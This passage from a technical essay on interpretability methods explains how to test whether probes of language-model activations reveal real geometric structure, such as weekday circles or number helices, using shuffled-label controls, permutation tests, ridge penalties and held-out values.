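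A value-level shuffle also destroys the similarity between neighbouring numbers, so a helix can fit the true order better than a shuffled order even if the model doesn't represent numbers as a helix.

#### Row-level shuffles

Suppose there are 100 training prompts for each day, and all prompts about one day give the same activation. A row-level shuffle then gives each day a random mixture of the seven points. The best prediction for Monday is the average of 100 random points on the circle, which typically lies about 0.1 from the centre. The predictions have an R² of about −0.01 when scored on the true positions. A value-level shuffle on the same activations gives an R² of 1 when scored on the shuffled positions.

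The row-level control would almost certainly fail whichever order a researcher treated as the true one. A circle in alphabetical order, for example, would beat it just as clearly as a circle in calendar order.

Independent relabelling can also change the training data in unintended ways. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers to multiple-choice questions, used a null that relabels the options separately for every question. It reports that the shuffled training sets contained many more distinct pairs of options than the real ones. In a check of 200 shuffles per fold on each test split, the null never had less information for estimating its effects as a result, but its training sets still differed in structure from the real ones.

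#### Within-group shuffles

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, let two models reason step by step, took the activation at each generated token, and inserted it into a run where the model was asked to answer the same question immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the activation alone whether that run would give the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by decoding the token's position.

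The first of two controls gave each position a random label, shared by all questions, so a probe could predict the labels only by recognising the position. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's exact success rate but randomised which questions were labelled as successes. The probe trained on the real labels outperformed the one trained on these shuffled labels on all 25 tasks in both models.

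A protein study, *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), shuffles binding-pocket labels only within each protein. Shuffling them across proteins would also redistribute pocket sizes, which would lower the null score for reasons unrelated to the probe.

For days of the week, the obvious nuisance variable is whether a day falls on the weekend. A model that only separates Saturday and Sunday from the working days already has part of the calendar circle, since those two days are adjacent. A within-group shuffle would shuffle the labels of Saturday and Sunday between themselves and those of the working days among themselves. For numbers, one could shuffle labels within groups that have the same number of digits.

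### A null test on hidden-Markov beliefs

Dai and colleagues used a row-level shuffle to check their probes of beliefs in Qwen3 1.7B. A belief is an estimate of the hidden state that assigns a probability to each possible state. With three states, all possible beliefs form a triangle, an example of a simplex, and the probe's output reproduced the intricate pattern of beliefs inside it. To rule out that a sufficiently expressive linear map could produce any target from the activations, they shuffled the beliefs across the training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and scored it on test examples with their true beliefs.

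This procedure cannot settle that question, because a probe trained on shuffled labels fails on the true ones however expressive it is:

1. The prediction of a ridge or least-squares probe at a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that add up to one.
2. Averaged over all shuffles, every training example has the same label, the mean. The prediction at every test point therefore also averages to the mean.
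3. The deviations of individual shuffles from that average only add error. The R² on true labels, averaged over shuffles, is therefore never above zero.

With about 3,277 training sequences and 243 principal components, an unpenalised probe would score about −0.08 on average on unrelated targets, and a ridge penalty would bring this closer to zero. A low null score shows that the real score depends on matching each activation with its own belief, and it helps rule out some errors in the code. But it provides little evidence about the triangle, because any other quantity that a linear probe can decode would also pass this test.

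Testing on new sequences gives stronger evidence against memorisation, at least after long contexts, where almost every history of symbols is new. At early positions, the same histories appear in training and test data, because three symbols allow only 3⁴ = 81 histories after four steps. If the activations for these histories are in general position, a probe on 80 or more dimensions can assign any belief to each of them, as with the weekdays. The relevant control at these positions would be a value-level shuffle that gives each history the belief of another.

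*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses beliefs from a related hidden Markov model as a control, in addition to shuffled and randomly drawn beliefs. A probe takes the activations for a sequence from one process and predicts the beliefs that an observer of another process would form from the same sequence. These beliefs are smooth, consistent functions of the same symbols, so they are a much stricter control than shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the activations carry information specific to the process that generated the sequence, which a row-level shuffle could not have shown.

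### Permutation p-values

One shuffle gives one control score, which may be high or low by luck. A permutation test repeats the shuffle B times and asks how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real score T. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study that uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, uses the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ T) / (1 + B).

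The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that common ways of calculating the p-value understate it by about 1/B. The error is usually small in absolute terms, but it can matter a great deal when researchers run many tests.

The spread of the shuffled-label scores matters as well as their average. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests a probe for distinguishing two kinds of dementia from recordings of brain activity. The probe scored 0.670, where 0.5 is chance. The shuffled-label scores averaged 0.517, but their standard deviation was 0.106, and the p-value was 0.0990. The formula gives this p-value when 9 of 100 shuffles match or beat the real score.

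For seven weekdays, more shuffles do not always lead to a smaller p-value. The real order is one of the 360, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/360, or 0.0028. Drawing 10,000 shuffles from the 5,040 assignments doesn't help. On average, about 28 of them will be rotations or reflections of the calendar order, which get exactly the same score, and the p-value will again be close to 0.0028. Other quantities have very different floors:

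| Quantity | Distinct orders | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four seasons on a circle | 3 | 0.33 |
| Weekdays, with the weekend kept in place | 120 | 0.0083 |
| Weekdays | 360 | 0.0028 |
| Twelve months | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

A circle of seasons can never pass such a test at the usual 0.05 level, even if it is perfect. The weekday circle can pass at one layer, but not if a researcher tests all 32 layers of a model separately and divides the threshold by 32, which lowers it to 0.0016. *Excess Separability* avoids this division by comparing the highest score over all layers for the real labels with the highest score over all layers for each shuffle. This requires using the same shuffle at every layer.

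A p-value also measures something different from selectivity. In the weekday example with all 4,096 dimensions, the calendar order beats the average shuffle by only 0.001, but fitting it requires the shortest weights of all 360 orders. With enough test prompts to measure such small differences, it would rank first and have a p-value of 1/360. Scoring the same probe on the centroids it was fitted to gives all 360 orders an R² of 1, so they tie and the p-value is 1.

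Each shuffle requires a new fit, because the test is meant to measure how well the fitting procedure can fit random labels. This takes little compute for linear regression. The predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so one can compute the matrix once and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 examples in each of two classes, take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut does not work for logistic regression, whose predictions are not linear in the labels.

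### Measuring the null score

Mehrafarin and Konstas scored their probes by the probability that a randomly chosen successful activation ranks above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.50, but both controls scored higher when averaged over the 25 tasks. The control with one random label per position scored between 0.599 and 0.625, depending on the model and layer, and the within-position shuffle scored between 0.529 and 0.552. The conclusion still holds because the real probes averaged about 0.84 and 0.80 in the two models at the main layers, but a weaker result might not hold up against these controls. On one task, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe scored 0.524, which is above chance but below the 0.545 of its position control.

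The gap between the assumed and the measured null was much larger in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. One of its tasks was to predict the colour of an object, and a probe succeeded if the right word was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Ten random guesses from the whole vocabulary would almost never include the right word, but there are so few colour words that a probe can do well by giving the common ones high scores for every object. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on six models, while their controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Without the controls, all six results would have counted as evidence that the activations contain the colour. By contrast, when the task was to predict the first letter of a word, a probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.912 and its control scored 0.346.

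The null can also vary from layer to layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* calculates a separate threshold for each layer because noise is easier to fit at some layers than at others. It then looks for the depth at which a signal first stays above its threshold for five consecutive layers. To test whether such an onset could arise by chance, it applies each shuffle to all layers at once, which keeps neighbouring layers correlated, and counts how many shuffled runs produce one.

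### Objections to control tasks

A high score on a control task can reflect the network as much as the probe. Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, since no representation contains the random labels. But if a network represents each word distinctly, any rule about words is easy to learn, including a random one. The same holds for weekdays that each have their own direction. This is less of a problem for fitted shapes than it seems, because there the control is used to test whether the identity of the values alone could produce the score. That test works whether the activations or the probe make the random labels easy to learn.

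Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into the objection in practice. Instead of training a separate probe, they learned a short numerical prefix that makes GPT-2 itself answer questions about part of speech. They tested this method and two ordinary probes on real and random tags, with both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

| Method | Trained model: real | Trained model: control | Random model: real | Random model: control |
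|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.80 points, which would make it the least trustworthy. On the random model, it scores barely higher than always choosing the most common tag. Its control score also falls from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the random one, which would not happen if that score measured only the method's own capacity. Li and colleagues conclude that the control score also depends on the representation.

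A high control score therefore means that the real score alone cannot show that the network has the real property, though the network may still have it. Selectivity is safest for comparing different targets with one probe on one set of activations, and harder to interpret across layers or methods. The random network provides a separate check, because it shows what the probe can do with activations unaffected by training.

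Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object to any limit on a probe's complexity. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about a property. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend using the best probe available, however complex, to find out how much information is present.

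The argument is sound for that aim, but a claim about shape is a claim about how the activations are arranged. If seven weekdays have seven distinguishable activations, the activation identifies the day and carries log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information when all days are equally common. It therefore determines the day's position in each of the 360 possible circular orders of the week. The mutual information between activation and position is the same for every order, so it can't show whether the activations follow calendar or alphabetical order. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to restrict how the probe can read the activations or predict the activations from the shape.

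## Held-out values, regularization and dimension reduction

A researcher can restrict a decoding probe by testing it on values it never trained on, penalising large weights, or reducing the number of input dimensions. The choice of test data matters most because it determines what the researcher can conclude from a high score.

### What each split tests

| Held out | Example | What a high score supports |
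|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New sentences about the same seven days | The probe recognises values it has already seen |
| Single values | Fit the numbers 0 to 99 without 43, then predict 43 | Interpolation: a new value lies where its neighbours imply |
| A range of values | Fit 0 to 69, then predict 70 to 99 | Continuation: the shape carries on, or repeats, beyond the fitted values |

Even the first split into training and test data needs care, because rows that look separate can share most of their content. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers that apply the same block of layers several times. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle through 16 nodes in shuffled order, followed by five questions about which node lies a certain number of steps after a given start. They trained linear probes to decode every node along the way. They first split 25,000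 question rows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so questions about the same cycle could fall on both sides. The five questions in a prompt have the same cycle and number of steps, and their starts are drawn at random, so some questions repeat. As a result, about 19% of test rows had a training row with the same cycle, start and answers.

They later split by prompt, with 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, so that no cycle appeared in both sets. In one model that they probed under both splits, the leak made no visible difference. The three intermediate nodes and the answer became decodable at layers 8, 12, 16 and 16 under the row split, and at 8, 11, 15 and 16 under the prompt split. The row-split probes covered only every fourth layer, so layers 11 and 15 would have shown up as 12 and 16.

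*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the same principle to texts. Its probes predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and many of the AI texts were versions of the human ones. Laubrock held out each human text together with every text derived from it, so a probe could not score well by recognising the topic.

A different test is to hold out single values. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, decoded numbers from 0 to 999 out of ordinary sentences in six language models, with different numbers in the training, validation and test sets. Accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases. Their probes could identify numbers absent from the training set because they calculate the weights for each number from sine waves, whereas a classifier with separate weights for each number could not.

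*Convergent Evolution* also tested its circular probe on held-out numbers, but not on held-out positions on the circle. The probe predicted the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999 from their embeddings. Its accuracy was 84% for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11%, close to chance, for one trained on three-digit addition. All ten last digits presumably occur many times in the probe's training set, so ten separate clusters in no particular order would pass this test as well as a ring would.

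Interpolation is an easy test for slowly varying coordinates. Suppose the activation for each left-out number is simply the midpoint of the activations for its two neighbours. A linear probe that fits the neighbours then predicts the average of their coordinates. For a sine and cosine pair of period T, that average is cos(2π/T) times the true coordinates, so R² = 1 − (1 − cos(2π/T))²:

| Period | R² from averaging the two neighbours |
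|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −3.00 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark left the numbers ending in 3 out of a helix fit and then projected them onto the helix, but they used only the period of 100, the easiest case in the table. In a harder test, they fitted the full helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted its predictions for the other 20% into GPT-J. The helix still restored more of the model's correct answers than a baseline with the same number of principal components.

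A held-out range tests periodicity more directly. The period-10 pair completes seven cycles from 0 to 69, so if the period is real, 70 should have the same pair as 0. There is no reason to expect this of a smooth curve without a period. The period-100 pair has not completed a cycle by 69, and testing whether it repeats would require numbers above 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component in GPT-J jumps at 100, and concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. A shape can therefore be real within a limited range even if it does not continue beyond it.

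Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole blocks to test their worry that a probe might build a map from country membership. For each test item, they calculated the proportion of items whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Llama-2 70B:

| Dataset | Held-out block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
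|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, since the probes could get the same result from membership in regions that cross national borders. When centuries were held out, the errors for dates barely rose. This is stronger evidence, but most held-out centuries lie between two fitted ones, so they test only interpolation.

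### Leaving out one of seven weekdays

Testing a probe on a weekday left out of training separates a real order from an arbitrary one far better than testing it on new prompts. In the earlier example of a noisy calendar circle in 4,096 dimensions, new prompts gave an R² of 0.9996 for the calendar order and 0.9987 for the average shuffled order. When the probe instead trains on six days and predicts the centroid of the seventh, with each day left out in turn, R² is about 0.85 for the calendar order and about −0.66 for the average shuffled order, measured against the mean position of all seven days.

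The probe can still fit any order of the six training days exactly, but the solution with the smallest weights places the left-out day according to its similarity to the other six. With a real circle, the left-out day resembles its calendar neighbours and lands about 61% of the way from the centre to its proper place. If all seven days are equally dissimilar, the probe predicts the average position of the other six. The seven positions average to zero, so this prediction lies opposite the left-out day's proper place, at a sixth of the radius. Every order then has a held-out R² of 1 − (7/6)², or −0.36.

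A good score therefore shows that the missing day lies roughly where the other six imply, and a probe cannot get such a score by memorising those six. The score cannot show that the model has a continuous ring, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday to test, or that the circle repeats, because eight days after Monday is Tuesday. The evidence is also thin, because the seven predictions come from heavily overlapping training sets and the lowest possible p-value is still 1/360. With only one day left out, a prediction at a random angle would be closest to the right day one time in seven.

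### How the ridge penalty shrinks a fit

A ridge penalty makes large weights costly. For one coordinate y of the shape, ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easiest to see one principal component at a time. After centring, component k has a singular value sₖ, whose square is the total squared spread of the inputs along that component. It also has a pattern uₖ of length 1, which gives the inputs' relative positions along it.

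1. The part of the target that follows this pattern has size uₖ·y. A weight a on the component predicts a·sₖ of it.
2. The cost of that weight is (uₖ·y − a·sₖ)² + λa², which is smallest at a = sₖ(uₖ·y)/(sₖ² + λ).
3. The prediction is therefore sₖ²/(sₖ² + λ) times the part it should match.

The factor is close to 1 when the spread is large compared with λ and close to 0 when the spread is small. The sum of the factors over all components is the effective number of free weights. This number equals the number of components along which the inputs vary when there is no penalty, and it falls towards zero as λ grows.

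Suppose the seven weekday centroids vary along six components. Two of them carry a calendar circle, with s² = 90 each, and the other four have s² = 1 and nothing to do with the calendar. The R² values below are for the seven centroids used in the fit:

| λ | Factor, circle | Factor, other components | Effective weights | R², calendar order | R², average shuffled order | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
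| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.091 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At λ = 10, the calendar order loses almost nothing, while an order that lies entirely in the other four components drops from 1 to 0.17. Shuffled orders average 0.45 because a third of each, on average, overlaps with the calendar circle. At λ = 1,000, the penalty removes nearly everything.

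The penalty favours the components that vary most, whether or not they contain the shape in question. Suppose the two large components reflected how common the days' names are, and a perfect calendar circle lay in two of the small ones. At λ = 10, the calendar order would have an R² of 0.17, while the average shuffled order would still have 0.45. Selectivity would be −0.27 even though the activations contain the circle.

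The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the data. With 1,000 nearly identical prompts for each day, every s² is 1,000 times larger, so at λ = 10 even the small components have a factor of 0.99. Adding prompts about the same days therefore removes most of the effect of a fixed penalty. Software that averages the squared errors instead of summing them avoids this, but gives λ a different meaning.

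In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address both problems in probes for yes-or-no concepts such as sarcasm. They rescale every dimension to the same variance on the training data, so that a few large dimensions don't dominate the penalty. They then choose λ on validation data and refit the probe to the training and validation data together. Their software averages the errors over examples, so they reduce λ in inverse proportion to the number of examples to keep the penalty's weight relative to the total error constant. Rescaling changes the singular values, and therefore how strongly the penalty affects each shape.

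### Hewitt and Liang's limits on the probe

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang compared ways of limiting a probe by their effect on selectivity. They tried smaller hidden layers, weight matrices of lower rank, weight decay (a ridge-like penalty), fewer training sentences, dropout and early stopping. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe's input or hidden layer during training. These are their results for parts of speech, in per cent:

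| Probe and limit | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12.1. In the same probe, dropout, the most popular method at the time, slightly raised accuracy on both the task and the control task. Early stopping also had little effect on this task.

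Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay worked better there, raising the selectivity of a probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. For the simpler bilinear probe on the same task, dropout was the most effective of the reported settings, with a selectivity of 16.7.

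Only some of these limits help with fitted shapes. Limiting the rank doesn't constrain a probe for a circle, because the probe has two outputs and its weight matrix already has a rank of at most 2. Using fewer prompts per weekday doesn't help either, because the probe still has the same seven weekdays to memorise. Weight decay and fewer input dimensions do help, because they make it harder for the probe to tell the values apart.

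### Choosing the penalty, and whether to retune it for the control

Hewitt and Liang warn that regularizing a probe for the usual reason, to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, is not enough to make it selective. Most words in their test sentences also occurred in training, so memorised tags worked on both. Similarly, values memorised for each weekday also work on new prompts about the same weekdays. In the example with seven centroids, if the prompts cluster tightly around them, tuning λ for accuracy on new prompts pushes it towards zero, where selectivity is zero. Raising λ to 10 lowers R² by only 0.01 and raises selectivity by 0.54.

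Tuning on left-out days doesn't change the chosen penalty much in this example, but it makes the choice less important. For any penalty up to 10, the R² on the left-out day is at least 0.96 with the calendar order, while the average R² across shuffled orders stays below −0.8.

A penalty tuned for accuracy does not always give a stable direction. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped 20% of their data and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The median across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Tuning also raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.08 points. With far less data, Jalal-Kamali found that ridge directions fitted to two halves of 100 prompts had a similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference between the two class means. The two methods separated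 new prompts about equally well, so accuracy did not reveal the instability.

For a control with shuffled labels, researchers can reuse the penalty from the real task or tune a new one. Reusing it measures how well this particular probe fits arbitrary targets, which is what selectivity is meant to capture, while retuning measures how well the whole procedure, including the tuning, fits them. A permutation p-value requires retuning, because otherwise only the real labels benefit from a penalty chosen to suit them.

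Reusing the real task's penalty for the control, instead of retuning it, can shift the control score in either direction. In the weekday example, a reused penalty of 10 gives the average shuffled order an R² of 0.45, while retuning on new prompts would bring it close to 1. When the shuffled labels cannot be learned, retuning selects a large penalty and gives a held-out R² near 0. A small penalty reused from the real task could push the control score well below 0 and inflate selectivity. Reporting the real and control scores over a range of penalties makes the result less dependent on one choice.

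### Principal components before the fit

Keeping only the first k principal components is an abrupt version of the ridge penalty that multiplies the kept components by 1 and the rest by 0. This restricts a decoding probe only if k is well below the number of distinct values, so Kantamneni and Tegmark's 100 components for 100 numbers removed nothing. For 100 numbers, the average fitted R² on shuffled targets would fall to 0.51 with 50 components, 0.20 with 20 and 0.09 with 9.

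Like the ridge penalty, this step can discard a real shape that accounts for little variance. The result depends heavily on which vectors go into the PCA, because components of individual activations also reflect wording, topic and other differences between prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components of their data separated types of entity, such as cities and landmarks, so a probe for location required more than a few. As they added components, the predicted order of places and dates became accurate much sooner than the predicted values did. They infer that the leading components already represent space and time, and that the others are necessary for converting the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

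Principal components computed from centroids mainly reflect differences between values, but computing the centroids requires the labels, so the PCA must exclude the centroids of held-out values. Even a PCA that doesn't use labels takes some information from the test data if they are included in it. Laubrock measured a mild form of this leak. He calculated the rescaling and the principal components once for each training set, including the parts on which he then tuned the penalty. Repeating these steps within each tuning split changed the probes' sensitivity d′, which is 0 at chance, by only −0.03 on average for one set of texts. The changes for individual models ranged from −0.20 to +0.12.

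### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe uses one penalty for the weights and another for the shape itself. Instead of fixing a shape in advance, it searches for the function f of the value v that the activations predict best, together with the weights w that predict it. It minimises

Σᵢ (f(vᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(v)² dv.

The first penalty is the ridge penalty. The second penalizes curvature, so it is zero for a straight line and large for a function that wiggles. Modell builds f from many short, smooth pieces called splines, which could follow almost any curve if curvature were not penalized.

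As written, the problem has a useless solution in which f, w and b are all zero, which makes every term zero. Modell therefore requires f to have variance 1 over the training data. He also requires its mean to be zero, since otherwise f could equal 1 everywhere, with b = 1 and w = 0. Each later function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the method produces a ranked list f₁, f₂, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction uₖ along which the activations vary with fₖ. The fitted shape is the curve u₁f₁(v) + u₂f₂(v) + …, or a surface if the value has two coordinates.

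For fixed penalties, an eigenvalue calculation gives the exact solution. To choose the penalties as well, Modell alternates between two simpler regressions:

1. Hold f fixed and find w by ridge regression.
2. Hold w fixed and fit f to the probe's predictions, with the curvature penalty.
3. Rescale f to a variance of 1 and repeat until it settles.

At each step, a formula can select the penalty without refitting the model on separate folds. Generalized cross-validation chooses the penalty that minimises

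(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (1 − E/n)²,

where n is here the number of inputs and E is the effective number of weights, including the constant. The denominator raises the error of flexible fits. The formula approximates the error from leaving out one input at a time, by assuming that every input influences its own prediction equally. Restricted maximum likelihood instead treats the penalised weights as random draws from a bell curve whose width depends on λ. It selects the λ that makes the data most probable after averaging over those weights. Modell offers both and used the second in his experiments. Neither formula knows which rows share a value, so repeated prompts about one weekday count as new evidence.

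Modell tested the probe on activations from Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. He used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so even with this much data, an unpenalised probe would explain about 28% of the variance of a random target on the training half of the songs, films and books, and 47% on the training half of the places. He kept adding functions until their R² on the test half stayed below zero.

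The first function of time was almost identical to the release date, so the ordinary linear probe had already found the best-predicted function of time. For places, the first function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the leading functions so that each was close to zero over most of its range. Five rotated time functions separated decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44, and many of the 32 rotated place functions picked out individual states.

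Those results don't resolve Gurnee and Tegmark's worry. We would expect functions that pick out states if the model mainly represented which state a place is in. The random split doesn't rule this out, because nearly every test place has training places in the same state. The stopping rule also uses the test half to decide how many functions to keep, so an unbiased count would need a third set of data.

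Modell notes that the method needs many more inputs than dimensions, possibly tens of thousands for the largest models, and suggests PCA for smaller datasets. If the inputs are in general position, no more numerous than the dimensions, and λ_w is close to zero, every possible f can be predicted exactly by some choice of weights. The first term of the objective then vanishes for every f, and the ranking of functions depends only on the curvature penalty. The leading function is a straight line, whatever the model represents. For seven weekday centroids and splines that join up at the end of the week, the first two functions would be the sine and cosine of the calendar circle, so the penalty would produce a ring from any seven activations.

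### Nested cross-validation and permutation of the whole procedure

Choosing a penalty by its score on some data makes that score too optimistic. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using inner splits to choose the penalty and outer splits to measure the result.

Jalal-Kamali used this design for his probe of clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B, where he had only 100 prompts for 8,192 dimensions. He divided the prompts into five groups with similar proportions of both outcomes. He tested the probe on each group in turn, choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation within the other 80 prompts. He then repeated the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times with shuffled labels for each layer he tested.

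Balanced accuracy with the real labels was 0.63 at layer 0 and up to 0.866 in the later layers (chance is 0.5). From layer 16 onward, it was higher than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. With 200 shuffles, no single layer could pass a significance threshold divided by the 20 layers tested, but the consistent result across the later layers makes a fluke unlikely.

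The permutation test shows that the activations carry information about the outcome, but some of it may come from the wording of the prompts alone. To check this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses. That probe reached 0.72, so only the remaining 14 points or so are evidence of something specific to the larger model.

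In that study, every prompt had its own label, so both the splits and the shuffles could treat prompts as separate cases. For a fitted shape, they have to operate on values:

1. Divide the distinct values into outer groups and set one group aside with all its prompts.
2. Using only the remaining values, rescale the activations, compute any principal components, and choose the penalty by inner splits that also hold out whole values.
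3. Refit the probe and predict the values set aside. Repeat for every outer group.
4. Give each value the shape coordinates of another, and rerun all the steps. Repeat this many times to obtain the null scores.

With 100 numbers split into ten outer groups, holding out one group leaves 90 values for tuning and fitting. With seven weekdays, holding out one day leaves six, and the inner split leaves five, which is too few to choose a penalty reliably. Fixing the penalty in advance is safer, as is using an encoding regression, which has only two weights per activation dimension for a circle and can be fitted without a penalty.

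## Controls that keep neighbouring values similar

A value-level shuffle removes both the similarity between neighbouring numbers and any shape. A circle of period 100 varies slowly, so it can fit better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, even on held-out numbers, without the model representing numbers as a circle.

### A random walk against the usual controls

A random walk has similar neighbours and no other structure. Suppose the activation for 0 is a random vector, and each later number adds an independent random step to the activation before it. With 100 numbers and many more dimensions than numbers, an encoding regression on these activations gives approximately these results:

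| Shape | R² on the random walk | Average R² after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Circle of period 100 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Single helix of period 100 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Circle of period 10 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Circle of period 5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The full number helix explains 83% of the variance of a walk that has no period. Nearly all of this comes from the linear term and the period-100 pair. The pairs with shorter periods fit the walk worse than they fit shuffled data, because activations that change slowly contain little fast variation.

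A decoding regression tested on held-out values does not detect this difference. On the walk, the probe with the smallest weights predicts a held-out number's coordinates on the circle by averaging those of its two neighbours, which gives the R² of 0.96 calculated earlier for a period of 10. With shuffled labels, R² is about −0.5. A period-10 circle therefore passes a test that uses both held-out values and shuffled labels, although it accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

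The same problem affects Kantamneni and Tegmark's projection of left-out numbers onto a circle of period 100. If the activations followed a random walk, the left-out numbers would also land between their neighbours, but the fitted ring would have a gap between 99 and 0 because the walk's ends are far apart.

### Why smooth data produce sine waves

PCA finds sine waves in a random walk even when none are supplied. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted its principal components against each other. The plots closely matched Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.

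They also derived the result for long walks in even more dimensions. The position along component k follows a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the walk, and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components therefore explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and a plot of the first two is a U-shaped curve. The cosines remain if a force pulls the walk back towards its starting point. As the pull gets stronger, successive points become independent and the variance spreads almost evenly over the components.

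The mechanism is easiest to see for values on a cycle. Suppose the dot product of two activations depends only on the number of steps s between their values, and call it K(s). The values' coordinates along each principal component form, up to a scale factor, an eigenvector of the table of all these dot products, which is a pattern that multiplying by the table only rescales.

1. Multiplying the table by the pattern cos(2πkv/n) gives Σₛ K(s) cos(2πk(v − s)/n) at value v.
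2. Expanding the cosine turns this into cos(2πkv/n) Σₛ K(s) cos(2πks/n) + sin(2πkv/n) Σₛ K(s) sin(2πks/n).
3. Similarity is the same in both directions, so K(s) = K(−s) and the last sum is zero. The table has simply multiplied the pattern by λₖ = Σₛ K(s) cos(2πks/n).
4. The matching sine pattern has the same λₖ. The two components therefore have equal variance and form a round circle.

For example, suppose the dot product is 8 for a weekday with itself, 4 for adjacent days, 2 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart. Then λ is 10.3 for the wave that goes round once a week, 3.9 for the second harmonic and 2.8 for the third. The basic circle explains 61% of the variance between the days, compared with 33% for noise, even though the example specifies only how quickly similarity falls off around the week. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park,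 2024) links principal components to Fourier waves in the same way for physical systems on regular grids. When the values don't wrap around, the waves are slightly distorted near the ends.

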